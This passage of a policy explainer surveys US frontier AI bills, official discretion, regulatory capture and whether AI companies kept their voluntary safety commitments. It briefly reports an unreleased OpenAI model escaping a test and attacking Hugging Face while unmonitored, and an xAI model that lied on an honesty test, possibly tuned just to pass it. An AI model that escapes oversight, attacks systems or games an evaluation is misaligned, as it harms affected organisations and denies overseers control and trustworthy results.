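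| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under the new regulator | Advanced models would need approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Emergency power to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |

Schiff's bill and an emergency power differ most in who has to act before a dangerous model reaches the public. The bill would require a company to get officials' approval before releasing a model, while an emergency power would let the company release it unless officials showed that the danger was serious enough to stop it.

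Suppose testers find that a model can design a cyberattack, but nobody has tried to use it for one. Schiff's regulator could withhold approval. Under the original FRONTIER Act, an official would first have to argue that a catastrophe was imminent. Even Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill and promotes independent checks on AI, wants the government to be able to act earlier.

#### Liability

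Amodei would leave the existing law on negligence in place. Companies would pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, and following the new safety rules would not protect them from being sued. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. Under ordinary negligence law, a company in Hugging Face's position after the July attack would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The draft might remove that requirement.

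The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a separate blueprint for AI rules, calls liability the hardest part to pin down. It also argues that liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences.

#### Start dates

Transformer reports that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, several generations of models later. The FRONTIER Act's reviews could not begin until the Commerce Department had licensed organisations to carry them out, and Schiff's approvals would need qualified examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology says generally that a compulsory check before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. Amodei's plan has no start date because it is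 not yet a bill.

#### Anthropic's own bill

The draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in the autumn was much weaker than what Amodei's essay proposed. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could have acted against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The department would have needed to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

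Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised Amodei's essay, but said the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that people should judge the company by its actions. Amodei has promised to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. He could back up that promise by endorsing one of the stronger bills in Congress, even if it goes beyond what Anthropic would have written.

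Other critics think the essay itself is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says nothing in it would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

### The proposals' chances in Congress

None of the three congressional proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

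That is a large majority, but not large enough to pass a bill over the president's objection. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, or about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes for it. 80,000 Hours, which favours strong AI legislation, thinks 60 votes are probably achievable, but that overriding a veto might require weakening the bill until it was not much use.

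The parties also disagree about state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. The change may win over Democrats who want states to go further, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, so the bill could lose its most important Republican.

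### Whether law is too slow

Critics can point to Congress's slow progress on AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte himself called the process "frustratingly slow" in September, when 11 AI bills had cleared a House committee and none had reached the floor. Supporters can reply that Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. But introducing a bill is easier than passing it.

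California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, and the Illinois House passed its bill unanimously. Illinois, which acted later, also went further. CSIS found that it kept a requirement for outside audits, which California and New York had both removed from their bills before passing them. But less strict bills have fared better, and California's governor vetoed a stricter one in 2024, a year before he signed SB 53.

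Legislators can also pass a single law that gives a regulator the power to test and stop models, rather than a new law for every model. The regulator can then use that power within days. Passing the law is the slow step, which is a reason to start before an emergency.

### Whether law would freeze bad standards

In 2024, Karnofsky warned that premature regulation "could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress". He then preferred to let companies try out rough commitments and revise them as they learned (*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, 2024). His later account of the pressure on Anthropic shows the weakness of that approach, but it does not prove that Congress would write better rules.

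The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily legislators can get the details wrong. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, with a fine of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it.

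A statute can avoid this problem by setting the goal and leaving the methods to people who can change them. Fathom says the original FRONTIER Act did this by requiring "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Competing organisations would develop ways to check that mitigation, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Anthropic's June proposal would have the government review at least once a year which developers the rules covered, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

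In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than basing rules on particular models. They argue that a threshold based on training compute can quickly become outdated, partly because a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it. American law takes a similar approach to finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

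These designs make a law easier to update, but somebody still has to decide what counts as adequate. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where an independent non-profit writes the standards and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. AI has no equivalent body yet, and until it does, licensed checkers could compete for clients by being lenient, especially if the companies choose and pay them. The threat of losing a licence would deter this only if the regulator had enough skilled staff to recognise a bad audit.

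## The case for limiting official discretion and industry influence

Some people distrust both the companies and the officials who would regulate them. They care less about whether a scheme is called "voluntary" than about who holds power under it and what stops them from abusing that power.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts an episode from May 2026 that illustrates the worries about both official discretion and industry influence. President Trump was about to sign an executive order on reviewing frontier models, and some company executives were already flying to Washington for the ceremony. About three hours beforehand, the White House called off the signing. David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on concerns from parts of the AI industry. Trump signed a similar order on 2 June, after officials had cut the government's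 early access to new models from up to 90 days to 30. The president had changed national policy after a private call, and the public could not hear or answer the caller's arguments.

### The fear of official discretion

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US non-profit that promotes new technology, approved of the June order's rejection of licensing. But he noted that the order sets no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model falls under the early-access period, or for officials to advise on which "trusted partners" may use the model before the public. Chilson warned that officials could use these gaps "to pick winners and losers". He still thought the order might improve on the informal dealings that came before it, which were already open to arbitrary use.

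By late June the government had restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, calls the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He thinks officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed.

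Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials would therefore keep refusing until they had a safety standard. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this. His prediction was too pessimistic, since GPT-5.6 went on general release in early July, before the government had finished its review framework. But approval without a standard gives the next company no better basis for planning than a refusal would.

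Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports giving officials the power to stop a model, provided that a law sets out a clear, fair and open procedure for using it and that officials base their decisions on technical evidence. The company said the June directive did not meet that standard. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had supported regulation before then. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing two days earlier.

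### How a request becomes compulsory

When officials who make a request of a company also hold a legal power they could use against it, the company may have no sensible choice but to agree, even if it is legally free to refuse.

Export controls give officials discretion over individual companies. The Commerce Department can restrict one company's product by sending a private "is-informed" letter, as the export control specialist Chris McGuire explained on ChinaTalk.

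Suppose officials ask a company to delay a release by two weeks, which would cost it $100 million. The company believes that an export control on the model would cost it $2 billion. If it thinks that refusing would create more than a 5 per cent chance of an export control, it should agree to the delay, because 5 per cent of $2 billion is $100 million. The company has this incentive even if the officials have not threatened an export control and are not considering one.

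Once the government has used this power, every later request it makes is more persuasive. The Cato Institute (2026) writes that nothing before June had suggested the government might use export controls this way. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to future frontier models. The two think tanks, one libertarian and the other close to the Democrats, seldom agree about regulation.

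Officials can also have leverage without a specific legal power. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's earlier intervention over access to Mythos, but refusing would have made a poor relationship worse. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes similar pressure on the whole industry, although Trump has not invoked the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make AI companies disclose information.

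The White House rejects this account. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies decide when to release their models. That is a fair description of the executive order. OpenAI may also have agreed to a limited launch because it shared the government's concerns, so its agreement does not prove that it was afraid. Officials' private statements matter more. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* cites a report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned Sam Altman not to release the model without prior approval. If the report is right, OpenAI knew that the government expected it to get approval first.

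An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. When a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a court to strike down. Companies may be reluctant even to complain. An adviser who works with major AI developers said they were "walking on eggshells", according to PYMNTS.

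### The safeguards critics want

These complaints point to six safeguards for any power to restrict a model:

- Published standards, so that a company knows what it must do before it spends money on a release.
- Written reasons. The June letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the government's concern, so the company had to work out for itself what officials wanted it to fix.
- Notice before a restriction begins, except in an emergency. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to cut off its customers abruptly.
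- Deadlines for officials, like the one in Josh Gottheimer's bill.
- An appeal to a court that can rule before the model loses its commercial value. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to overrule a restriction.
- The same test for every company with a model of similar ability, whatever its relations with the government.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) includes the last two and offers legislators some stronger limits as options. One would require a regulator to sue before imposing any penalty or restriction. Another would bar the regulator from acting on its own assessment of a model's danger. It would instead have to point to a specific violation, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

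That last limit could be dangerous. Suppose a company and its evaluator both judge a model safe, and an intelligence agency then learns that a foreign group is using it to plan an attack on a power grid. If the company has filed its reports and the evaluator did its job properly, the regulator would have no violation to cite. Anthropic presents the limits as options that legislators can combine or leave out, and legislators would be wise not to apply this one in emergencies.

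### The fear of industry influence

For more than a year, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 he said it was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He has made a more specific argument against Amodei's latest plan, writing that its requirements impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

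If an audit costs $5 million, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. The large company might welcome the rule, even if it found the audit a nuisance, because the audit is a heavier burden on smaller competitors.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with Sacks, cites the airlines as a precedent. It argues that they gained control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. The piece argues for product liability over audits because the cost of liability rises with what a product does.

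Developers of open-weight models have a different problem from small companies, because they cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. If a regulator ordered companies to restrict a released model, Anthropic could comply, though it would lose money, whereas Meta could not if the model was open-weight. Start-ups that build on open models could suffer too, even if the law exempted them, because developers might stop releasing those models.

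In August, David Sacks warned of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers. Sacks fears that an AI version would begin with voluntary standards, which would later become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage.

Other critics share the suspicion of large companies but want more public control over them. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that the public can't see the government's voluntary review framework, its evaluations, or which companies are shaping the framework. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, says AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author" (Chalfant (2026), in *AI titans influencing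 regulation*). Unlike Sacks, who would leave companies fewer rules to capture, Hauser would keep the rules and stop companies from writing them.

Hauser's approach requires officials who understand the technology. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says governments are so far behind that they "often don't know what questions to ask". Nathan Leamer, whose group is affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, thinks excluding the companies would produce "ignorant policy". Hauser accepts that the government should collect as much information from them as possible. But when only a company's engineers can say whether a proposed test would work, the company can end up writing the policy. Publishing the engineers' advice would at least let rivals and independent researchers dispute it.

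Official discretion can also increase industry influence. Just Security points out that the June order has agencies design the review framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Developers and officials then choose the trusted partners together, and the order sets no criteria for the choice. This gives the White House control over who can use the best models and the leading companies a say in which other businesses get them early.

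The article suggests that large companies may prefer such an arrangement to a statute if they are confident of their access. By the end of June, many lacked that confidence. PYMNTS reports that a trade group representing some of the leading AI companies was calling for "a formal process".

### A company can have two motives

In August, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture. He said the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The company's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. The start-up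 with $10 million in revenue would therefore pay nothing for an audit.

This is a good answer on small companies, but it does little for large developers of open models. It also leaves a safety problem. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter.

Critics also question Anthropic's motives. Townhall describes financial links between the company's investors and groups that campaign for AI safety. Sacks disputes the independence of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. These links are a reason to ask who would choose and pay the evaluators, but they don't show whether compulsory testing is a good idea.

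A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also expect to profit from a rule against the danger. Sacks himself has acknowledged that Anthropic may be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Since outsiders cannot measure sincerity, they do better to examine what a rule would do, including which companies it would cover, how its costs would vary with company size, whether an open-weight developer could comply and who would pick the evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

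In September, Sacks proposed a test of Amodei and Altman's sincerity. He told them in a post that their two companies were the frontier and could slow down without anybody's permission. If they refused, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

The test works only if Anthropic and OpenAI have a long lead. The other Townhall piece puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, the two companies could lose their lead during a six-month pause, even if both were sincere. They would then have good reason to want a rule that also bound Meta.

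### The defence of discretion

Officials need some discretion because models differ in ways that legislators cannot fully anticipate. A small model trained for hacking may be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes marketing copy. An expert who examines both models can account for this difference, which a threshold based on training operations does not reflect.

Some of the evidence also has to stay secret. If the government published its test questions, a company could train a model to pass them. Explaining how officials learned of a planned attack could expose an informant. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a classified test helps officials favor some companies over others, but they think the cyber threat justifies using one. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested a compromise in which the National Security Agency would keep its test private but let anyone submit a model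 for testing.

A danger can also appear before there is a rule for it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complains that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic before the June order's testing process could even have begun. A defender of the department could reply that waiting would have left a model that officials considered dangerous on the market. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration's motives but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It says Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily.

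These are strong reasons to let officials act first and explain later, but not to exempt them from explaining at all. A judge can examine classified evidence in private, and an emergency restriction can expire unless a court upholds it, an option in Anthropic's framework. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that a government without a settled process will still act after a serious attack, but in a panic and probably too broadly.

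### The facts in dispute

Supporters of voluntary commitments, supporters of binding rules and critics who distrust both officials and companies disagree partly about values. They also disagree about facts:

- whether companies keep their safety promises when doing so is expensive;
- whether courts and regulators can already enforce those promises under existing law;
- whether officials have punished a company for criticising them or refusing a request;
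- whether the US government has treated similar models from different companies alike;
- whether European and state regulators use their powers, and use them evenly;
- whether rules cost small and open-weight developers more than they cost the leading companies;
- whether voluntary or uneven rules leave dangerous models unchecked.

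## Whether companies have kept their safety promises

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises, broken a few and rewritten several of the most demanding ones. The evidence is strongest for the 2023 White House commitments, because four researchers checked them company by company. Most of the evidence on later promises comes from campaigners, journalists and the companies themselves.

### The White House commitments

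Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge. A company got one point for an indicator if its own published documents showed it had done what the excerpt asked, and zero otherwise. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two of the four researchers scored every company independently, and all four then settled the disagreements.

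| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers such as weapons, hacking and self-replication, with outside experts as well as staff | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
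| Publish what models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52 per cent. An earlier version of the paper gave 53 per cent, and Wang and colleagues still use that figure in their results section. Most of the difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets full marks for protecting model weights in one table and zero in the text.

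Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A zero score matters more for Meta, which trains frontier models, than for signatories that train few models of their own.

The high score for marking AI-generated content is partly a result of the scoring method. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. With that commitment excluded, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77 per cent instead of 80.

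#### How a promise became a score

The signatories promised to set up "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who try to steal model weights. It was supposed to be as strong as the protection for their most valuable trade secrets.

Wang and colleagues looked for a company document showing that such a programme existed. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one among its security standards. OpenAI and Amazon did not get the point. In Amazon's case, the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models.

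The score for protecting weights also included two other indicators: general cybersecurity, which Anthropic passed, and limiting access to staff who need it, which Anthropic failed. It therefore scored two out of three, or 67 per cent, and no company scored higher.

Anthropic earned its point by saying that it had a programme, but the researchers could not test whether the programme would catch a thief. Amazon may have had a better programme that it did not disclose.

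#### Earlier and later signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The July group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off.

The kind of company explains the scores better than when it signed. Inflection signed in July and scored only 37 per cent. The other six July signatories averaged 74 per cent, and all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. The September group included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, whose main business is not developing such models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the July group's business practices better. If so, some of the July signatories may have scored well for doing what they would have done anyway.

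### What the scores leave open

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof of compliance, so it does not show that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company can guard its weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description might help a thief. But for each indicator on weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the need for secrecy does not justify all the zeros.

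The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI got full marks for testing its models, but the scoring rule gives one point for testing whether it is careful or hurried. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024, in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

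It is also unclear which models the pledge covered. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it let a company release a weaker model without testing it. The September text changed the comparison to the company's own best existing model. The researchers sensibly scored each company's flagship model, but a company with a low score could argue that it had never released a model the pledge covered.

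The study has no scores from before July 2023 either, so it cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what it can do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Those agreements came after the pledge, and the need to sell models doesn't explain them as easily, but the companies might have signed them without the pledge.

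### The promise to publish safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to follow them. Each framework was to set levels of risk at which the company would take specific precautions. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the signatories. By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, five of them had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not. The institute was still urging Mistral, a French company, to publish a full framework.

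The record of all 20 signatories is less clear. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 frontier companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. That figure combines new and revised frameworks and does not separate signatories from other companies, so it does not measure how many signatories complied.

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, five months before it promised in Seoul to have one, so the promise cannot have been the reason. xAI is a better test of whether the promise influenced companies. It published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and a more complete version in August, six months late. Although xAI broke the promise, the promise still seems to have affected what it did, since a company with no interest in the deadline would probably not have published the placeholders.

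### How good the frameworks are

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has graded companies in four editions of its index. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and governance. It used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

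| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Yes |

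The Future of Life Institute's grades assess the quality of a company's safety framework, not whether the company follows it. A company could fail despite fully following a weak framework, or earn a B- for a strict one that it sometimes ignored. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without publishing a framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The panel may also grade more harshly than most. Its members include Stuart Russell, who thinks companies should not decide alone, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though endorsing it is closer to taking a political position than to following a safety practice. The institute keeps the individual grades secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panelists agreed on Anthropic's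 C+ or gave grades as far apart as an A and an F.

The panel's specific criticisms are easier to check than its grades. It found that the newer frameworks are more complete but sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. xAI, for example, has no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject the recommendations.

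### Promises that companies broke

Showing that a company broke a promise requires a specific commitment that was still in force and conduct that contradicted it. Such cases are fairly rare, partly because few promises are specific.

One of the best documented cases concerns xAI. In a framework published in August 2025, the company said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks on its own. Gallagher describes the limit as having no exception for coding models, so the release looks like a breach.

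xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49 per cent, just inside the limit. That may mean that xAI adjusted the model until it passed this one test. It may also mean that the limit worked and xAI made the model more honest than it would otherwise have been. Only the company's training records could settle which.

The case against Google is less certain. Google promises in its safety framework to re-evaluate a model after an update that makes it materially more capable. On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google published no new safety report. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests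 and found the model safe.

A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If that is right, the public had access to a frontier model for seven days before Google published its safety report, and Google's first answer was wrong. Google may still have kept its promise to evaluate the model, since it could have run the tests on time and published the results late.

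### Promises that companies rewrote

A company that announces a change to its own policy has not broken the old version. The best-known example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was free to do this and did it openly. But it withdrew the promise because pausing alone had become too great a sacrifice, and the promise had been valuable because it would apply in that situation. Anyone who had relied on it, such as an employee who joined because of it, had no say in the decision.

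Anthropic's new policy still has the best grade of the nine. The Future of Life Institute credits it for committing to outside audits but wants Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

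#### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI added an escape clause to its safety framework in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Using the clause would not break OpenAI's promise, because the framework allows it.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. A company that says it will match its rivals gives them a reason to be careful, as in the repeated example of firms A and B. It also avoids losing customers to a firm that has skipped the tests.

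The least careful company can then set the standard for everybody. OpenAI's threat to relax its safeguards deters only a rival that worries about OpenAI's safety, and a company careless enough to trigger the clause may not care.

#### Rewriting a threshold as a model reaches it

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening its safeguards: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in the framework. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra 16 days later, on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding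 each step.

OpenAI rewrote a safety rule just as it began to apply, which looks suspicious, but the company also accepted substantial restrictions on its training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing they need. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

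The release did not obviously break the old framework. OpenAI had promised to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model, even during development, and it said it had greatly strengthened its protections. It was up to OpenAI to judge whether they were sufficient.

#### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have two frameworks. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the compliance document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without tying safeguards to them. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework still covers practices beyond what the law requires.

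Companies may keep the documents separate simply because the laws define risks in their own terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it uses legal thresholds for training compute, which the Preparedness Framework does not. But having separate documents also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the one it can rewrite with less legal risk.

### Promises too vague to break

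Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, almost a quarter, and the researchers attributed much of this to the wording of the pledge. A company will rarely have to admit to breaking a promise if two people who have studied the promise often cannot agree on whether the company has kept it.

Assessments differ on whether companies kept their commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer in July 2024 that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, which the commitment was supposed to cover. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that met the wording of the commitment but left out important problems, such as tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks. OpenAI may have improved its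 programme in the meantime, or the graders may have interpreted the commitment differently.

Safety frameworks have similar gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. When Astra approached that level a year later, OpenAI had to work out its response under commercial pressure. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also centred on unclear wording. OpenAI released the model in February 2026, and critics say it lacked a safeguard that the company's framework required.

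A vague promise can be honest, because nobody in 2023 knew how to test a model for every danger on the White House list, and a precise promise might have committed companies to a useless test. A company can still be precise about what it understands. xAI's limit on lying was crude, but it is one of the few promises where an outsider could use a single number to show a breach.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI provided the best example of a company keeping to a safety standard against its commercial interest. On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October.

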